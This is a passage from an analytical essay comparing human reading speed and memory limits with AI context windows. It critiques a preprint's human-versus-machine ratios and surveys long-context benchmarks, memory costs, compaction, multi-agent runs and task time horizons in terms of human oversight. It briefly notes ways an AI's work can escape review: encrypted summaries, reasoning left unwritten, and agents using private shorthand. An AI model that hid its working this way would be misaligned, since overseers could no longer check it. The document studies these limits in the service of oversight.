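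In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went. Oberauer concludes that the limit falls on temporary links between items more than on the items themselves. If this is right, a manager with six suppliers in mind would remember that one had raised prices and another had delivered late, but mix up which supplier did what. This is probably the best support memory research offers for the limits premise, because that premise is about information in combination.

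### How experts get around the limit

Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a long-distance runner who learned to hear strings of digits as running times and could repeat up to 80 of them. The runner could still repeat only about seven words from a list, like everyone else, so the training had taught a technique for remembering digits without improving memory in general.

In 1995 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that people manage feats like this using what they called long-term working memory. In their account, an expert stores new information in long-term memory as it arrives, in a structure built up over years of practice, and keeps only a few retrieval cues in short-term memory. Some of their evidence came from ordinary reading. When experimenters interrupt readers between sentences with an unrelated task demanding enough to push the text out of short-term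 memory, the readers are a little slower on the next sentence but understand the text about as well as before. The interruption should have destroyed their understanding if they had held it only as four chunks in short-term memory.

This counts against a simple version of the limits premise, which treats a manager as able to hold only four items in mind. A purchasing director with twenty years in the trade can readily recall the state of forty suppliers, because each new fact fits into what they already know. But this skill takes years to build, doesn't transfer to other fields, and depends on new information fitting that existing knowledge. If a model finds a pattern across four hundred invoices that the trade has no name for, the director may be hardly better able to keep it in mind than a new hire.

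### Reading speed

For decades, the usual figure for reading speed was 300 words a minute. In *How many words do we read per minute*, Brysbaert (2019) checked this against 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute.

The wholesaler's million tokens would therefore take about 53 hours to read at the average rate, 42 hours at the top of the normal range of speeds and 71 at the bottom. These figures are extrapolations, because the longest study Brysbaert found had people read for 80 minutes per condition, and nobody has timed anyone reading a million tokens of invoices. Brysbaert also checked whether people read faster in short tests and found no sign that they do.

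The manager's reading would probably be slower than this. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying for facts, and looking for a mistake in three years of supply records is closer to those than to reading for interest. In an older theory, the reading researcher Ronald Carver put memorising at 138 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert doubts that readers have such distinct speeds, apart from a difference between reading and scanning, but Carver's figures give a rough idea of the range. At his rates, memorising would take 91 hours and scanning 19. According to research that Brysbaert cites, people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

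### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to measure all human activity on one scale. They take a task with a clear criterion of success, work out how many different outcomes a person could have chosen in the time, and convert that number into bits. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the fingers strike the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes this rate as the uncertainty about the outcome that a person can eliminate each second.

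Slow fingers don't explain the result, because people also take in information slowly when they don't have to move quickly. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube, put on a blindfold and solve it. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second.

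The figure of about 10 bits a second summarises rates that vary a good deal. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading English and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Estimates also depend on how researchers measure predictability. An earlier estimate for speech across 17 languages was 39 bits a second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates about 13 for English conversation. Its figure is lower because it uses a language model to account for the preceding words, which make the next word less surprising. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) notes more generally that a better predictive model can encode the same speech in fewer bits. By the same logic, a contract in familiar wording contains less information for someone who has read a hundred like it than for a beginner.

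Zheng and Meister argue that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and that people have the illusion that the rest is sharp because they can always look there. This is their reply to people who object that they see far more than 10 bits' worth of detail at a glance. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has a better objection, that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but that the argument seemed "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports the same distinction from a published comment by Sauerbrei and a colleague, J. Andrew Pruszynski. Reviewing a memo is a conscious task, so Sauerbrei's objection doesn't apply to the manager.

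The bit rate adds little to Brysbaert's figure as a measure of reading. At one bit a character, 238 words a minute comes to about 20 bits a second, and the million tokens still take 53 hours. Zheng and Meister also claim that conscious thought is serial. People follow one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. A faster connection to the brain would not change this. Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink, which makes brain implants, is to let people keep up with AI through a high-bandwidth link. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would use the link at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone can already handle. If they are right, the only way to help the manager is to reduce what needs reading.

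### Eliav's "effective context span"

To put people and context windows on one scale, Eliav's preprint defines a person's effective context span as the amount of text over which a reader, in ordinary digital conditions, understands and remembers enough to put the information together. The formula is:

span = session length in seconds × 5.28 tokens a second × comprehension factor

The 5.28 is Brysbaert's reading rate converted at 1.33 tokens per word. The session length is the total time an office worker spends reading one document, including returns to it after interruptions. The comprehension factor is meant to allow for rereading.

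| Year | Session length | Comprehension factor | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,515 seconds | 2.0 | about 16,000 tokens |
| 2022 | 593 seconds | 1.5 | about 4,700 tokens |
| 2026 | 284 seconds | 1.2 | about 1,800 tokens |

The reading rate is the only one of the three inputs that anyone has measured. Eliav bases the session length on work by Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who timed how long office workers stayed on one screen before switching. The average fell from 150 seconds in 2004 to 75 in 2012 and 47 in 2016–2020. A session includes several of these stretches, and Eliav estimates how many. Dividing the session lengths by Mark's figures gives ten visits to a document in 2004, nearly thirteen in 2022 and six in 2026. The 2026 figure is therefore right only if people halved their visits to a document in four years. Eliav suggests that AI tools have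 made it less necessary to go back to the source. That's plausible, but Mark's data end in 2020, and she interprets the last years as a plateau.

Eliav acknowledges that the session lengths and the factor are assumptions. However, the session lengths are oddly precise for estimates, and they exactly equal 16,000, 4,700 and 1,800 divided by the other two numbers. Eliav seems to have started from the round totals and worked backward to the session lengths.

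Eliav's comprehension factor seems to adjust the 2004 span in the wrong direction. Eliav doubles the span from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 because people with long, quiet sessions could go back over earlier passages. Rereading surely improves understanding, but it would have happened within the 25 minutes already counted, so a person who rereads covers less text in that time.

The span also declines at a different time from Mark's measure of attention. Eliav's year-by-year table puts the span at about 13,500 tokens in 2017. It had dropped by only about 16% by then, while Mark's measure had fallen by more than two-thirds from its 2004 level. Nearly all of the span's decline comes after 2017, when Mark's measure was either flat or missing. The six scenarios in Eliav's sensitivity analysis all keep the 284 seconds and vary only the comprehension factor.

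Without the factor, and with sessions kept at the ten minutes Eliav gives for 2020, the current span would be about 3,200 tokens, down from 8,000 in 2004. Readers may well have become more distracted, but the estimated fall of almost 90% rests mostly on assumption.

### The ratios and the growth rate

Eliav divides Grok 4.20's context window of 2 million tokens by 1,800 and gets a ratio of 1,111 to 1. For a million-token window, the ratio is 556 to 1. Because models use long inputs imperfectly, Eliav also calculates a "quality-adjusted" ratio of between 56 and 111 to 1, assuming that only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens of the window are useful.

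These ratios compare the most a machine can accept with what a distracted person does on an average day. Eliav admits this and says that the direction matters more than the number. Still, it's easy to see how much depends on it. Eliav cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models, on which the average request had grown to just over 6,000 tokens by late 2025. That average is only about three times Eliav's average for a person. For a comparison of maximums, someone who read for eight hours would get through about 152,000 tokens. Grok's window is thirteen times that, and Eliav's quality-adjusted window is about the same size. (The reader would have forgotten much of it by evening, but then Eliav's adjustment marks the machine down for what it loses and makes no such deduction for the person.)

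The quality-adjusted range of 56 to 111 only just reaches Eliav's hundredfold threshold for the breakdown of ordinary review. With a span of 3,200 tokens instead of 1,800, the range falls to roughly 31 to 63, below the threshold. Whether review has already broken down by this test therefore depends on a session length that nobody has measured.

The growth rate for AI has a plainer problem. Eliav fits an exponential curve that starts at 512 tokens in 2017 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, which means doubling every 14 months. After nine years that gives

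512 × e^(0.59 × 9) ≈ 104,000 tokens,

which is about a nineteenth of the 2 million in Eliav's own table for 2026. Going from 512 to 2 million takes almost twelve doublings, and twelve doublings in nine years is one every nine months. A standard least-squares fit to the yearly figures in the table gives a rate of about 1.05, or a doubling every eight months, far outside Eliav's stated margin of error. The preprint also says that context windows have grown by an average of 150 million tokens a year, when 2 million tokens over nine years is about 222,000 a year.

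Context windows grew faster than the preprint says, so correcting the rate strengthens Eliav's case about machines. A smooth curve describes this growth poorly, because about seven of the twelve doublings on Eliav's list happened in the fifteen months from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024.

### Four yardsticks

Eliav says AI overtook people around November 2022. That date is based on one human quantity, but there are at least four reasonable candidates.

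A person can keep about four chunks in mind at once, which is five or six tokens if each chunk is a single word. In a one-hour sitting, a person reads 14,280 words at Brysbaert's rate, or about 19,000 tokens.

To estimate how much a person reads over a month or a career, this section uses an illustrative figure of 40,000 tokens a day. That is about 30,000 words, or a little over two hours of reading. At that rate, a person reads 1.2 million tokens in a month and about 440 million in a thirty-year career, or nearer 280 million if they read only on working days. As a check, *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) takes two books a week as a reasonable bound on a person's reading. That pace gives 3,120 books in thirty years, or about 416 million tokens if the books average 100,000 words.

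| Yardstick | Tokens | When context windows passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Items in mind | 5 or 6 | By 2017 at the latest |
| One hour's reading | 19,000 | 2023 |
| A month's reading | 1.2 million | 2024 or 2025 |
| A thirty-year career's reading | 440 million | Not by March 2026 |

The last two dates come from Eliav's list, which runs to March 2026. In February 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of a million tokens, slightly less than a month's reading. In April 2025, Llama 4 Scout had one of 10 million tokens, well over a month's reading. No context window on the list is as large as a fortieth of a career's reading.

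Depending on the measure, AI passed people before 2017, passed them in 2023, or hasn't passed them yet. The career figure counts what a purchasing director has read over thirty years, which is in long-term memory, a person's largest store. The machine's counterpart to that is its training data, not its smaller context window. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or nearly 700 careers' worth.

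For someone who has to check an AI system's work, the useful measurements are those in the middle of the range, such as reading time. GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens already held about two hundred times what its users could keep in mind at once, but they could read all of it in about three minutes. Reading a million tokens takes 53 hours, which is more time than the manager has before the Friday deadline. Since 2019, the input has come to take much longer to read, but a manager can shorten that time by paying for help or sharing the work with colleagues. Ten people could divide the wholesaler's records and finish in under six hours each, although none of them would have read all the records.

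### Tokens held and ideas understood

Token counts, which all these comparisons use to measure how much someone knows, are a poor measure of it because they give the length of a text in a particular encoding. The wholesaler's invoices would take several times as many tokens in a wordy file format as in a plain ledger, but the manager would learn nothing more from the longer version.

The measurements of people seem to depend more on content than on the number of symbols. Brysbaert found that reading rates in other languages are fairly predictable from the number of words each language needs to convey the same message as English. Speakers of fast languages convey less information per syllable, so the 17 languages in the speech study had similar information rates. Typists slow down sharply when they type random characters, even though the keys are the same. In a model's context window, however,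 a thousand tokens of gibberish take up as much space as a thousand tokens of a contract.

Ideas have no standard unit, but a single idea can summarize a great many tokens. Suppose a supplier's delivery logs contain 5,000 entries of 100 tokens each. A manager may need only one fact from those half a million tokens, which is that the supplier has been late twice as often since it moved warehouses. Anyone who knows the supplier can hold that fact as a single chunk. A model could have every entry in its context window and never have made the connection.

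Compressing text into ideas loses detail. The manager who remembers the warehouse move has lost the individual entries, including the one showing that the supplier changed its name. A machine that still has the exact text in its context window can be asked a new question about it tomorrow, while the manager would have to go back to the files. This is an advantage of holding tokens, though a searchable archive shares some of it.

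Oberauer's result suggests that even a short explanation might be hard to grasp if it relates many things to one another at once. "Drop this supplier if fuel stays cheap, unless the Danish contract lapses before the new depot opens, in which case keep them for frozen goods only" is under forty tokens long. Most people would have to read it twice, and with a few more conditions they would need to write it down. The manager could work through those conditions one at a time on paper if they can be separated. But if an explanation makes sense only with a dozen relations in view together, the manager could not follow it, whatever its length. Neither reading rates nor context windows measure how often AI systems' reasons are like this.

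## Trends in how much AI systems can take in and use

People's reading speed hardly changes from year to year, so how fast the capacity gap widens depends on how fast AI capacity grows. In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. It also found that the input length at which top models reach 80% accuracy had risen more than 250-fold in nine months. Its data end in June 2025. Since then, the leading models' context windows have barely grown, but models have become much better at using what is in them.

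### How Epoch measured the growth

Epoch estimates that the longest context windows grew 30-fold a year among models released from May 2023 onwards, with a 90% interval from 10-fold to 50-fold. It collected the context windows of 123 such models, kept those that were among the ten longest on their release date, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date.

The selection rule makes this slope steeper. The first ten models in the data qualify automatically, because there aren't yet ten others to beat. They include Llama 2-70B, which had a window of 4,000 tokens and came out in the same month as Anthropic's Claude 2, which had 100,000. By March 2025, even a million tokens was no longer enough to qualify. The single longest window grew more slowly. From Claude 2 in July 2023 to the end of the data, it grew about 11-fold a year if the record is Llama 4 Scout's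 10 million tokens, and less than 5-fold a year if it is Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million.

Epoch based the 250-fold figure on two tests of how well models handle long inputs. Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model can follow a long story. MRCR tests whether it can retrieve a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains a similar one. Accuracy usually falls as the input gets longer, so Epoch fitted a line to each model's scores on each test and worked out the input length at which the line crossed 80%. It then averaged the lengths from the two tests. Only 30 models had results on both. For the others, Epoch estimated the missing length from the one it had, although one length predicts the other only loosely.

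The 250-fold rise seems to come from Epoch's fitted line. The best model in September 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 80% at 6,855 tokens, and the best in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached it at 876,930, a 128-fold rise. Epoch's line rises 3,000-fold a year, or about 260-fold over the same eight and a half months. The 90% interval for the yearly rate runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold, which corresponds to a rise of between 40-fold and nearly 1,000-fold over the period. Epoch acknowledges that the rate is hard to estimate precisely.

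| Model | Released | Context window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,855 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 1 million | 25,747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,930 |

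In these data, the size of a model's context window is a poor guide to its usable context. Llama 4 Scout had by far the longest window, but reached 80% accuracy only up to about 350 words. OpenAI's o3 had a usable context 270 times as long, with a window one-fiftieth the size. Most of the models that did well write out reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, had a usable context of 4,886 tokens, compared with 175 for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model released two months later.

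The two rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro are a reason for caution about the exact numbers. Google may have improved the model a great deal between May and June, but a 34-fold jump between two releases with the same name suggests that the measure is also very sensitive. Fiction.liveBench doesn't test inputs longer than 192,000 tokens, so any length above that on this test is an extrapolation. The results also depend on the task. When the MRCR conversation contained eight similar passages instead of two, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens. Four hundred invoices on the same template are closer to the eight-passage test than to the two-passage one.

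### Windows in late 2026

Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared in February 2024 with a standard context window of 128,000 tokens. Google's *What is a long context window?* says a limited group of developers and business customers could try up to 1 million tokens in a private preview. Three months later, Google doubled the maximum to 2 million tokens. *2 Million Tokens of Context & More* equates this to roughly 1.4 million words or 22 hours of audio.

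In November 2026, the leading models have context windows of about one million tokens, roughly what Google was previewing in early 2024. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives its window as 1,050,000 tokens, the same figure that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives for the previous model. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, the mid-tier model in its current family, a day later, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) gives its window as one million. Anthropic lists a one-million-token window for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names coding, reasoning and vision among the areas improved.

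This is what Epoch's growth rates would have predicted for November 2026, from two starting points with a million tokens each:

| Starting point | At 10-fold a year | At 30-fold a year | At 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 560 million | 11.5 billion | 47 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 26 million | 124 million | 255 million |

Even the most forgiving extrapolation, which starts in June 2025 and uses the lowest growth rate in Epoch's interval, overshoots actual context windows by a factor of about 25. Using the central rate and the earlier start overshoots them by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch reported the trend accurately enough for the period it covered, but much of the growth came from a burst that ended with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the fitted line keeps rising as if that burst had continued.

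Since then other companies have mostly been catching up. Anthropic kept its standard window at 200,000 tokens until 2026, although from August 2025 developers could try a million with Claude Sonnet 4 in a public beta. An Anthropic help page from partway through the change lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 at a million and all other models at 200,000 or more. OpenAI's window shrank for a while. GPT-4.1 had a million tokens in April 2025, but eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* gives 400,000 for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 Scout still has a window of 10 million tokens and Grok 4.20, on Eliav's list, has 2 million, but other companies have not raced to match them.

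A million-token window may also hold fewer than a million tokens of documents, because the model's reasoning and answer can count towards the total. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input and can write up to 128,000. The wholesaler's records, at about a million tokens, would not quite fit.

### What a long context costs

Nearly all large language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model turns every token into a key and a value, both lists of numbers. To process a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones, and the closer the match, the more of the corresponding value it mixes in. Every layer, or stage of processing, does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

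If a model compares every token with every earlier one, an input of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per attention head. That is 500 billion comparisons for a million tokens and 50 trillion, a hundred times as many, for ten million. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input, so attention's share of the total rises from a small part for a short letter to what can be most of it for three years of invoices.

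Memory is the other expense. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, since working them out again for each new word would be hopelessly slow. The space this takes is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The head size is how many numbers are in each list. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs

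2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 megabytes per token. Those are the dimensions of Llama 3-70B, a mid-sized model from 2024. A million tokens therefore take up about 330 gigabytes. The same text in an ordinary file would take about 4.5 megabytes, so the model's working copy is some seventy thousand times larger than the original.

The memory that holds the keys and values has to be fast, which usually means it is attached directly to the AI chips. Nvidia's 2025 B300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 terabytes. If the server held nothing else, it could store the keys and values of 7 million tokens. That is enough for seven customers with a million tokens each, or more than a thousand with the 6,000-token requests that were average in late 2025. The actual capacity is lower because the model's weights also take up memory.

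Prices reflect some of this. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, but OpenAI doubles the input rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A request with 272,000 tokens of records costs $2.18, and one with the full 922,000 costs $14.75. If the wholesaler pays a bit more to keep the keys and values stored for half an hour, each follow-up question in that time adds about 74 cents for the records. That is little money for a company deciding whether to drop its second-largest supplier. Google charges less. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists a price of $3 per million input tokens and no surcharge for long requests.

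A million-token window is affordable, but companies stop there. In an essay on much longer contexts, Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window and chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run. Lack of demand is probably another reason, since most requests are short. Neither barrier is permanent, but both suggest that companies will offer bigger windows when customers will pay for them, rather than on a schedule.

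### How well models use long inputs

The first popular test of long inputs was the needle in a haystack, in which a tester hides one odd sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Models soon got nearly perfect scores. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, of the database company Chroma, argued in *Context Rot* (2025) that the test was too easy, because the question often shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model only has to match them.

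Researchers tested 18 models on harder versions of the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find a sentence hidden in a long text. When the question and the hidden sentence had less wording in common, accuracy fell faster as the text grew longer. Adding sentences that resembled the right answer also lowered accuracy. Models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay. In another experiment, models answered questions about past conversations, given either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the roughly 300 tokens that were relevant. All of them did better with the short version, although the full history contained the same information. Models even made mistakes when copying out a long string of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. Copying requires no understanding, so length alone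 caused some of the errors.

Those models are now old, and retrieval has improved a great deal since. On a revised version of MRCR with eight similar passages and a million tokens of input, Google reported 26% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Anthropic reported 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, against 18.5% for its Sonnet 4.5 from the previous September. In June 2025, the best model on Epoch's list did well with eight passages only when the input was as short as 8,000 tokens. These gains are much stronger evidence of growing capacity than any change in window size over the same months.

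Retrieval covers only part of the forecast's capacity premise, which is about information that a system holds *and uses together*. Finding the right passage among eight uses only one passage. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests combined use more directly. Its questions require a model to classify or extract something from many pieces of a long text and then count or compare the results, for example to find the most common category. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got less than half of these right at 128,000 tokens. A similar question for the manager would be how many of the four hundred invoices include a fuel surcharge. Newer models surely do better, and any of them could write a short program to do the counting, but they would then be using a tool that the manager could also run.

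A long context can also hurt a model's performance as it works. Epoch's essay mentions Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Models sometimes began to behave erratically and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Users see a milder version in long chats, where a model fixates on earlier mistakes until it is easier to start again. In these cases, more context made the system less predictable by making it perform worse. Someone who knew this could still predict some failures from the length of the conversation.

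### Working past the window

Because context windows have stayed near a million tokens, developers have found other ways for models to work on more material. One is compaction, in which a summary replaces the record of a model's earlier work. An agent going through the wholesaler's files might read 900,000 tokens, write a 5,000-token summary, and continue with only the summary in its context. It can repeat this for as long as the budget allows. Compaction is now a standard feature, and the documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* includes a guide to it.

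Summaries lose details. If a detail, such as the supplier's change of name, has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the detail is lost, the agent may count one supplier as two, with no sign in its current context that anything is missing.

Compaction can make the agent easier for a person to model, though. If the summary is plain text, the manager can read its 5,000 tokens in a quarter of an hour and know everything the agent has kept in its context from days of work, which briefly shrinks the capacity gap to almost nothing. But developers don't always keep summaries readable. When OpenAI added compaction to its programming interface, it returned an encrypted item that customers could pass back to the model but couldn't read.

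A model can also keep notes in files and look them up later. Anthropic tested this by having models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without persistent file-based memory. The memory helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Claude Opus 4.8, so models seem to be getting better at deciding what to write down and when to read it. Anthropic also says Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. A million-token window can't hold that much, so some of the earlier material must reach the model through notes or summaries.

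Longer outputs also add capacity. A model that can write 128,000 tokens can work through a problem in many small steps, each using the results of earlier ones, much as the manager can handle a complicated set of conditions by writing them down. These steps help an overseer only if someone reads them, and a person would need almost seven hours to read 128,000 tokens. Even then, the overseer would not see any reasoning the model didn't write out.

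The largest increases come from running many agents at once, each with its own context. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. The run was new in scale, totaling almost 20,000 hours of agent time, or about as many hours as one person works full-time in ten years. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre told CNN that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. He also says that a team in Copenhagen had already made essentially the same finding.

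If each agent had filled a million-token window, the team would have held 950 million tokens, far more than any single context window can hold and more than twice what a person reads in a thirty-year career. But each agent sees only its own share, and a coordinating agent sees only what the others report. If 950 agents each send a 1,000-token report, the reports alone nearly fill a million-token window, so the coordinator has to work from very short reports or add a layer of intermediate coordinators.

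A team of agents is therefore a bit like the ten colleagues who divide the wholesaler's records between them. It does well when the question splits into parts, and poorly when the answer depends on two facts that go to different agents and seem unimportant to both. Dividing the work should also make the team easier for people to study, because information passes between agents only through messages and shared files, which people can log. This makes the team nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The division would no longer make the team easier to study if the agents exchanged so much information that it became as hard to survey as the records, or if they came to use the private shorthand that Horvitz and West worry about.

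### The length of tasks models can finish

How much a system can take in is a poor guide to how much reasoning it can do with that material. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a more direct measure called the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and worked out how each model's chance of success fell as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

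METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. A year later, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval around that estimate ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it would start to fail.

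The horizon grew nearly fifteenfold in a year by the central estimate, and sixfold by even the low estimate. Claude's window grew fivefold between those two models, from 200,000 tokens to a million, which may have helped. But Google's models had offered a million tokens since early 2024 and couldn't do anything close to a day's work. Better reasoning and tool use seem to explain more of the growth than the larger window does.

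The newest models have gone well beyond METR's tasks in some cases. During testing before its release, Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form that a computer can check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to lead a project towards the same goal. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second for 30 hours would produce 5.4 million tokens, so work on this scale can't fit into a million-token window and has to rely on files, summaries or other agents. One success doesn't show how often the model would succeed at other five-year projects, so this result isn't a time horizon. It does show that a system with a window of that size can complete work that no person could follow as it happened, although in this case nobody has to, because a proof checker can confirm the result.

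A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and it was about five times shorter. A model with a 14-hour horizon may therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about three hours. A supervisor also can't tell from the horizon which half of the long tasks will fail, which is what they would most like to know.

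### The case for 10 billion tokens

In an essay, Epoch considers what would happen if models could take in 10 billion tokens and use them well. The main benefit would be continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Current models retain little of what they learn from users once a conversation is over. An employee who has spent a year at the wholesaler knows which drivers are reliable and whose estimates to distrust, and much of that knowledge is not written down. Epoch suggests that a model could acquire such knowledge just by keeping its whole working history in context.

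The number of tokens needed to record someone's work depends on the format. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens each, a million tokens cover only about half an hour of computer work, and 10 billion cover almost eight months of continuous recording, or nearly three years of eight-hour working days. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch estimates that everything a person reads, plus a running transcript of their thoughts at speaking speed, comes to about 100,000 tokens a day, or some 35 million a year. So today's million-token windows could hold ten days of someone's working life, and a year would need a window 35 times larger. A window that size seems much more achievable than one of 10 billion tokens, provided that text captures what matters.

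Longer contexts would also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For some tasks, such as choosing a research direction, it takes months to find out whether an attempt worked. A model with a long enough context could attempt such a task from beginning to end, and another model could read the whole attempt and grade it. Epoch also imagines models using their idle time to review recent experience and draw connections, so that they start the next day with a context that is better organised than a raw log.

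If a model like this worked, it would be the strongest support for the forecast. Its behaviour would depend on years of experience that no person had read, and two copies in different companies would act differently for reasons found only in their histories. Eliav's worry about reviewers would then fully apply. People could still search a model's history, which they can't do with the experience of a purchasing director who has spent twenty years in the job, but they would find only what they thought to look for.

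Epoch acknowledges two bottlenecks. One is cost. The other is that longer tasks slow down research, because developers have to wait for the results of each experiment. Epoch quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who said experiments are easy when models respond instantly, but "it's actually much harder when they take three hours to respond." Epoch thinks both bottlenecks can be overcome, and argued that the consequences could come very soon if the trends continued at even a fraction of their pace. Context windows, at least, have since grown too slowly for that.

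By the memory formula, a single conversation of 10 billion tokens would take up 3.3 petabytes at 0.33 megabytes a token, enough to fill the chip memory of about 1,400 eight-chip servers. Sending those tokens once would cost $160,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for long inputs. Full attention would need 100 million times as many comparisons as it does for a million tokens.

Better hardware alone won't close that gap soon. Memory on Nvidia's leading chips grew from 80 gigabytes in late 2020 to 288 in 2025, or about 29% a year. If context windows grew only at that rate, they would reach 10 million tokens in nine years and 10 billion in thirty-six. Companies do link more chips together, but each conversation then uses more of them.

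Changes to the models could help much more. The example model already cuts its memory use to an eighth by sharing 8 key-value heads among its 64 attention heads. DeepSeek's V3 stores keys and values in compressed form and needs about 70 kilobytes a token, less than a quarter of the example's figure. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the memory again in most designs. A few more improvements of this size would make 10 or even 100 million tokens practical on existing machines, so the pause since 2024 need not be permanent. Reaching 10 billion tokens would take many more such improvements or a different kind of memory.

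Some of the savings come from using less of the context at a time. In an experimental model from 2025, DeepSeek replaced full attention with a quick first pass that selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one to draw on, however long the input is. The context window can therefore grow very large without a matching increase in how much the model combines at each step. But the selection changes from token to token. A thousand-token memo could involve two million selections in each layer, many of them repeats, so a log of them would not give the manager a short list of what to read.

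## Experiments on predicting AI behaviour, alone and with tools

Researchers can measure directly how well people predict a model's behaviour, rather than inferring it from the size of the model's context window. They show a person how a model answered one question, ask the person to predict its answer to a related question, and then ask the model that question. A model is simulatable to the extent that these predictions are correct. Most of these experiments use inputs of a sentence or a paragraph, so they are better evidence about whether people can predict AI systems at all than about whether long contexts make prediction harder.

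### Predicting answers from explanations

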